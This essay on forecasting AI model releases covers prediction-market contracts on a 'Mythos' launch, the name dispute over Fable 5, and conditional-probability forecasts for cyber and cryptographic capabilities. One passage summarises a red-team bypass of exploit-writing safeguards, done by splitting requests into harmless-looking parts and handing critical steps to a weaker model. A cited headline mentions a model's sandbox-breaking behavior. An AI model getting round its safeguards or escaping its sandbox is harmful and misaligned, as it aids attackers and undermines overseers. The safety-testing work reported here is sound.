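### Misjudged launch or misread rule?

The traders correctly anticipated the public release of a Mythos-class model, but they were wrong about its name. The price for 1 August rose by 24 points in the six days before the model came out as Fable 5.

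Some traders seem to have ignored the rule or assumed that Kalshi would apply it loosely. Octagon AI summarises their complaints that Fable 5 was effectively Mythos, that the distinction was just semantics, and that the exchange was enforcing the rule arbitrarily to avoid paying. Others replied that the fine print had always required the name Mythos.

A trader could also have read the rule correctly and guessed the name wrong. Journalists were reporting a public version of "Mythos", and nobody outside Anthropic could be sure what the company would name the product. The Kalshi price kept rising even though there was already evidence for another name. Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* dates speculation about a "Claude Fable" to early June, when people spotted "claude-fable-5" in model listings.

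A price of 92% implied only an 8% chance of a different name, a delay past July, or any other problem. Traders who took the name condition seriously would have put that chance higher, so much of the error probably came from misreading the rule or not reading it. We can't tell from the price how many traders made each mistake.

On 9 June Anthropic released more to the public than it ever had before, so the size of the fall in Kalshi's price doesn't show that the company's plans had become more cautious. A forecaster who used that price to measure access to Mythos-class models would have lowered their estimate on the day the public got access.

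### Thin trading

When few people trade, a price may reflect one person's order or an opinion that is weeks old. ClearMarket lists Kalshi's prices on 3 June as 94% for a release before 1 November, 87% before 1 December and 89% before 1 January. These can't all be right, because any release before November also meets the two later deadlines, so neither can have a lower probability.

At those prices, a trader could have bought Yes for January at 89 cents and No for November at 6 cents, a total of 95 cents before fees. At least one of the two was certain to pay a dollar. In an active market, traders take such offers until they disappear, but only $211 had been traded on the November contract in the previous 24 hours.

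Polymarket's follow-up question, *Next Mythos-Class Model released by…?*, had even less trading at the start. It opened on 10 June and showed a 47% chance of another public model by 31 July, 63% by 31 August and 81% by 30 September, on $492 of trading in total, only $3 of it on the July deadline. Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September, one day after the August deadline. Orrery records that a contract on the same model, expiring on 9 September, stood at 45 cents on 21 August, eleven days before the launch. It had no recent trades, so its price could not reflect any new evidence.

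The last traded price can be especially misleading after news. On 1 September, Kalshi's year-end contract on the name Mythos traded between 13 and 39 cents within an hour, and its last price of 25 cents came from a sale of 38 contracts, worth less than $10. Hari's range of 15% to 24% runs from the highest offer to buy to the lowest offer to sell. Forecasters should also report a range when those two prices are that far apart.

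Thin trading is a weaker explanation for the 92%. On 3 June, only about $18,000 had traded on the 1 August contract. By September, the total was almost 243,000 contracts, each worth up to a dollar. That total includes trading after the collapse, so it doesn't show how much money supported the 92%. But interest in June was much greater than the early figures suggest. More traders can remove inconsistencies between deadlines, but they don't correct a misreading that most of them share.

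A market price is therefore useful evidence about a launch only after a forecaster has checked what would make the contract pay. If the contract pays on the launch being forecast, the price in a heavily traded market deserves considerable weight. Otherwise, the forecaster must first convert the price into a probability for that launch, which may depend on a guess about a product name.

### A question that measures absorption

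The question below is about exploit writing and uses the same deadline as the 92% forecast. It doesn't mention a product name.

*Will Anthropic put a model on general release, beginning before 1 August 2026, that meets all four of these clauses?*

1. *Ability.* With its cyber safeguards off, the underlying model writes complete exploits in at least 70.8% of attempts on Anthropic's Firefox test, which was Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic or a government institute must publish the score within 90 days of the launch. The score of a restricted model with identical weights counts.
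2. *Access.* Anyone in the United States can use the model by signing up or paying, at any price, without individual approval from Anthropic.
3. *Safeguards.* A measure that Anthropic has publicly described blocks exploit writing by default for all these customers. They cannot switch it off without approval, and published tests show that it works on plain requests.
4. *Duration.* The model meets the access and safeguards clauses for 30 consecutive days. The 30 days must begin before the deadline but may end after it.

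The ability clause allows the restricted model to substitute for the public one because outsiders can't switch off Fable's classifiers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, noted at launch that Mythos 5 had no independent evaluations. The 90 days give testers time to publish without changing the release deadline.

The question resolves to Yes for Fable 5. Mythos 5, which is the same model, scored 88.4% on the Firefox test. Paying customers could use Fable 5, its classifiers blocked exploit writing, and it stayed on sale for 30 days after it returned on 1 July. The next table changes one of the question's four clauses at a time and keeps the other three the same.

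| Clause changed | New condition | Fable 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes, after 30 July | Available from 1 July |
| Ability | Safeguards stay on during the test | No | Classifiers stopped all offensive work |
| Ability | Model must be called Mythos | No | Anthropic called it Fable |
| Ability | Model must be Mythos Preview itself | No | Fable 5 is a successor |
| Ability | Model must complete every attack that Mythos Preview completed | No | Mythos 5 had not repeated the industrial control attack |
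| Access | Model must be free | No | Anthropic sold it to subscribers and businesses |
| Safeguards | None required | Yes, after 30 July | The other clauses still hold |
| Safeguards | Customers must be able to write exploits | No | "Absorbed and open to all" never happened |
| Safeguards | Nobody may have bypassed the block | Disputed | A reported bypass led to the June suspension |
| Duration | One day is enough | Yes, on 9 June | Public launch |
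| Duration | The 30 days must start on launch day | No | Suspension after three days |

Moving the deadline one month earlier also changes the answer. If the 30 days had to begin before 1 July, Fable 5 would miss the deadline by one day.

None of the contracts that paid on the June launch required the model to stay available. Polymarket's 9 June question resolved Yes even though Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off on 12 June. Polymarket then opened a new question about whether access would return, and that contract rose 74.9 points in a day, to 99 cents, as Anthropic restored the model, according to Orrery. The new question's rules described Fable 5 as "also known as" Claude Mythos, although traders on Kalshi had just lost their stakes over the difference between those two names.

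A question also needs a named source and someone to settle disputes. ClearMarket found no committed source in Kalshi's name question and graded its clarity C. Solflare's page for the same contracts, *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, included the line "Outcome verified from OpenAI", which looks like a leftover from a question about another company. On Polymarket, holders of the crypto token UMA decide unclear cases by vote. For the absorption question, Anthropic's launch post and system card could settle most of the clauses, with the UK AI Security Institute's results as a second source on ability. If no qualifying score appears within the 90 days, the question should be cancelled rather than resolved as No, because missing test results are not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

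## Putting a forecast together

A forecasting question with several clauses resolves to Yes only if all of them hold. Its probability is therefore a product, with one factor for each condition:

*P(Yes) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(S | R, A) × P(W | R, A, S)*

*R* is a general release by the deadline, *A* is the ability reaching the threshold in the released model, *S* is the required safeguards, and *W* is anything else the wording requires, such as a published score. The bar means "given", so *P(A | R)* is the chance that the ability reaches the threshold if the release happens.

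### Why the factors must be conditional

The formula is exact, but forecasters often fill it with probabilities of slightly different events from the ones it specifies. A common mistake is counting a condition twice. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a public model will reach some score by June. That 60% already includes the chance that the developer releases a model. Multiplying it by an 80% chance of release gives 48%, which is 12 points too low.

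Treating linked conditions as independent can also make the answer too low. Suppose Anthropic has an 80% chance of finishing better classifiers by June, and a 95% chance of releasing a new model if they are ready but a 20% chance if they are not. The overall chance of a release is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 80%, and the chance of a release with the better classifiers is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. Multiplying the 80% chance of finishing the classifiers by the 80% overall chance of a release gives 64%, because it leaves out that a release is more likely when the classifiers are ready.

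A dangerous ability can also make release less likely. Suppose half of a developer's new models have a dangerous ability, and it releases 90% of the harmless models but only 50% of the dangerous ones. It releases 70% of its models, and 25% of all its models are both dangerous and public. Multiplying the 70% release rate by the 50% share of models that are dangerous gives 35%, which is too high.

### Will an Opus model match Mythos 5.2 by June?

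The Opus question is whether, between 7 December 2026 and 30 June 2027, Anthropic will put a new Opus model on general release that, with its safeguards off, matches or beats Mythos 5.2's score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench. The model must also have classifiers that block offensive cyber work by default, and Anthropic must publish a comparable score within 90 days of the launch.

CyScenarioBench suits this question because newer models can still score higher on it. On the Firefox test, by contrast, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98% of attempts, so newer models can hardly do better. Irregular bases the CyScenarioBench scenarios on real incidents, adds simulated employees and defensive monitoring, and keeps the tasks private so that models cannot learn them in training. But Anthropic says each developer's scores come from different tasks, so the 61% listed for OpenAI's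 GPT-6 Cyber can't be used to predict an Opus model's score.

**The chance of a new Opus release within 206 days is about 80%.** Anthropic has launched a new Opus model about every 81 days since August 2025, counting the current wait. At that constant rate, the chance of another within 206 days is 92%. Anthropic's pause on new frontier releases lowers that chance to 84% if it delays Opus by two months, and to 65% if it delays Opus by four. Judgement-based weights of 30% for no delay, 40% for two months and 30% for four months give 81%, rounded to 80%. The pause could last longer than four months, but Anthropic may also have a finished model ready to launch when it ends.

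Recent progress on the classifiers is weak evidence that the pause will be short. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, with cyber blocks down about 60%. Anthropic said the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. This progress reduces false alarms, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are good enough for more capable models, which is what the pause is about.

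**The probability of sufficient ability, given a release, is 75%.** A new Opus has to beat Opus 5.5's 67.6% by 8.7 points. The Mythos line gained 14.6 points between 5.1 and 5.2, and Opus 5 gained 9.3 points over Opus 4.8 on the older set of nine challenges. A gain of either size would be enough. But of the last two Opus models, Opus 5.5 matched the newest restricted model at its launch and Opus 5 did not, so the cautious estimate is 2/4, or 50%. The required gain is modest enough to justify raising that to 60% for the next Opus.

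Anthropic may also launch more than one new Opus before the deadline. After a two-month pause, the release rate implies a 64% chance that a second follows the first in time. If the second also has a 60% chance of success when the first falls short, the total probability is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.64 × 0.60, or 75%.

**The estimated probability of safeguards, given both other conditions, is 97%.** Anthropic has blocked exploit writing in all five of its public Fable and Opus models since June, so the cautious formula gives 6/7, or 86%. That is too low for a model that has reached 76.3%, because Anthropic tightens safeguards as cyber ability rises. Sonnet 5 solved only 3.3% of the nine challenges in Anthropic's testing and had lighter safeguards, while the stronger Sonnet 5.5 got the strict limits Constantin described.

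Anthropic's formal risk tiers support the same estimate. The higher tier covers models that can run cyber operations entirely on their own and develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but still blocked offensive work in the public version because the model had performed so strongly. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a classifier, which helps determine whether to block it.

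The question requires only a default block, even if people can bypass it. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and never got a complete exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, it got one by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. If the question also required that nobody ever bypass the block, this factor would be far lower than 97%.

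If the other conditions are met, the chance that the result also satisfies the question's wording is 85%. Anthropic could launch a qualifying model without publishing its CyScenarioBench score. The cyber section of the Mythos 5.1 system card doesn't include one, and the 61.7% appeared on the product page for Mythos 5.2, 69 days after the launch. Anthropic could also change the tasks or drop the benchmark, as it dropped CyberGym once models scored too close to the maximum.

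The product is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.97 × 0.85, or 49%. The next table varies one factor at a time and leaves the others at their central estimates.

| Factor | Estimate | Plausible range | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Opus released | 80% | 65–92% | 40–57% |
| Score reached, given release | 75% | 55–88% | 36–58% |
| Offensive work blocked, given both | 97% | 92–99% | 47–50% |
| Comparable score published, given the rest | 85% | 70–95% | 41–55% |

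The forecast depends most on the ability, closely followed by the release. The safeguards make a release possible, but they hardly affect the forecast because Anthropic is so unlikely to launch such a model without them. The forecast would be 23% if every factor were at its lowest and 76% if every factor were at its highest. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a reasonable range is 30% to 65%.

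This version of the question resolves No if the score is missing. A question meant to measure ability should be cancelled in that case instead, and under that rule the forecast would rise to about 56%.

A more direct estimate, based on earlier models, is higher. Opus 5.5 came out 168 days after Mythos Preview, 105 days after Mythos 5 and 21 days after Mythos 5.1, and its cyber ability at least roughly matched that of all three. Each of those intervals is shorter than the 233 days between Mythos 5.2 and the deadline. Three matches in three cases give a cautious estimate of 80% for release and ability together, compared with 60% from the factors. But all three matches come from one model, which came out before Anthropic paused its releases. The direct estimate is a reason to take the upper half of the range seriously, but not to replace the 49%.

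### What the companies have said about cryptography

Cryptographic attacks are harder to forecast because the developers are withholding much of the evidence. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

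The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent anyone from using the models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner.

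Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the statement doesn't name any affected algorithm. It also describes two US government notices from 2 December that seem to conflict. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, issued with two other federal bodies, it said it saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack is possible in principle but still needs a lot of work or computing power.

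*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) is consistent with this reading. It reports that the developers have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The article also reports that officials have rejected or pulled back several models, which it does not name. If the article is right, the government already restricts releases more than the public record suggests.

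The word "unreleased" in the joint statement describes the models when the researchers tested them, not necessarily now. VandeHei dates the private talks with the government to the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both launched new flagship models since then, so a model with this ability may already be on sale.

### Will a public model have that ability, with its use blocked?

The cryptography question is whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google will put a new model on general release by 30 June 2027, say publicly that it can find new attacks on widely used cryptography, and block that use by default.

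The ability clause needs the words "widely used." In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Without "widely used," Anthropic could satisfy the clause by saying that the next Fable can do what Mythos Preview did.

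Even without counting Anthropic, the past launch rates of OpenAI and Google imply a 99% chance that at least one of them will release a new flagship model within 206 days.

**Given a release, the probability that the model has this ability is 65%.** At least two companies have had models with the ability, and withheld abilities have usually reached a general release. Mythos-class cyber ability did so in only 63 days. If skill at attacking cryptography comes with mathematical skill, as exploit writing seems to come with programming skill, developers will find it hard to leave out of later models. The estimate is not higher because developers or the government may hold back the models that have it. No past case shows how strong that effect is, so 65% is mostly a judgement.

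**Given both earlier conditions, the forecast for safeguards is 85%.** Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to add safeguards against this use. But research on breaking cryptography can look like ordinary mathematics, so a classifier may not reliably tell them apart. A developer might instead monitor accounts, which would not count as a block.

**The probability of a statement, given the rest, is 30%.** Developers sometimes announce that a public model has a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. With cryptography, however, the companies are consulting the government about what to disclose and when. Their own systems may remain exposed until mid-2027, so their reason for saying little could last until the question closes.

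The product is 0.99 × 0.65 × 0.85 × 0.30, or 16%.

| Factor | Estimate | Plausible range | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship released | 99% | 97–100% | 16–17% |
| Ability present, given release | 65% | 40–85% | 10–21% |
| Use blocked, given both | 85% | 70–95% | 14–18% |
| Developer says so, given the rest | 30% | 10–55% | 5–30% |

A reasonable range for the answer is 5% to 30%. The factors before the public statement multiply to 55%, so the public is slightly more likely than not to get a model that has this ability but is blocked from using it. The answer is lower mostly because nobody may publicly confirm that the model has the ability. The 55% is more useful for judging risk, even though outsiders may never be able to score it.

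The forecast changes a lot with the deadline or the threshold. By the end of 2027, the companies should have moved their own systems, so the ability might be 85% likely and a public statement 50% likely. With the block still at 85%, the forecast would be about 36%. If attacks like those from July counted, the ability would be perhaps 95% likely, but a block might be only 60% likely because the promised safeguards cover only widely used cryptography. With a 50% chance of a public statement, the forecast for June would be about 28%.

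### Events that should change the estimates

The new probabilities below come from changing the factors that the news affects and multiplying again. They do not also apply separate likelihood ratios, because that would count the same news twice.

| Event | Opus question (now 49%) | Cryptography question (now 16%) |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 January, Anthropic ends its release pause | 58% | Little change |
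| On 31 January, the pause continues and no new Opus is out | 36% | Little change |
| In mid-February, a new Opus scores 72% | 47% | Little change |
| In mid-February, a new Opus launches without a score | 36% | Little change |
| By 31 March, the government formally restricts models with this ability | Slightly lower | 10% |
| By 31 March, a developer describes this ability in a restricted model's system card | No change | 30% |
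| On 31 March, the pause continues and no qualifying model is out | 17% | 8% |

If Anthropic released an Opus in February that narrowly fell short, the Opus forecast would barely drop. Anthropic would be releasing models again, and at its usual pace there would be an 81% chance of another Opus before July. A continued pause would lower the forecast much more, because it would leave less time for a release and provide no evidence of whether the next model is good enough.

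Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, but this should hardly change either estimate, because a model that begins training then is unlikely to be on general release by the end of June.

### Does splitting a question improve the forecast?

Experiments on splitting questions into parts have had mixed results. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to estimate either quantities directly or the parts of the same problems. The people who worked from parts were more accurate, especially on subjects they knew little about. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, found no improvement in accuracy or in how well people's stated confidence matched their results.

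Both experiments tested estimates of quantities, not of chains of conditions such as a release followed by a safeguard. They suggest that splitting a forecast into parts is worth trying when the forecaster has little sense of the overall answer, as with withheld capabilities, but they don't show that it will help.

Splitting a forecast into parts also creates errors. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%. Similarly, a forecaster who lists every way a launch could fail may come to think failure is more likely.

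Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015, Nate Silver's *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, or about 2% overall. Trump's win doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but a candidate who has survived the early stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so the later probabilities should be higher. Raising the last five stages to 80% each would have made the overall forecast about 16%.

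Forecasters can limit these errors by using few factors, assigning probabilities as high as 97% when the evidence supports them, and checking the result against a direct estimate. Four factors of 90% multiply to 66%, while four factors of 97% multiply to 89%, so habitual caution about each step can make a likely event look doubtful.

### False precision

Some people will object that numbers like 49% imply knowledge nobody has, because multiplying rough estimates does not make them more reliable. In the Opus question, the release factor is based on six intervals and the ability factor on two earlier launches, and the weights for the pause are guesses.

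The objection is right about the digits, since the evidence doesn't separate 49% from 45%, and a forecaster should report the Opus answer as "about even, from 30% to 65%". But replacing the numbers with "quite possible" would keep the same guesses and make them harder to see. With the numbers shown, someone who thinks the pause will end in January can change the 80% to 92% and get 57%, leaving the other estimates as they are.

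Explicit factors can also be scored separately, sometimes before the whole question is settled. For the Mythos contract, Hari estimated an 85% chance of another launch and a 25% chance of the Mythos name. After Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November, these estimates had Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.06, respectively. Hari also listed government action as a risk but gave it no separate probability, so nobody can check how much it contributed to the forecast.

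Scoring a few forecasts proves little, however. If events that a forecaster calls 50% likely happen 60% of the time, it takes about 100 resolved questions to detect the error with reasonable confidence. Scoring each factor separately gives more results per question, but not always four. If Anthropic releases no new Opus by June, the forecaster can score the 80% estimate but not the 75%, 97% and 85% estimates, which all assumed a release.
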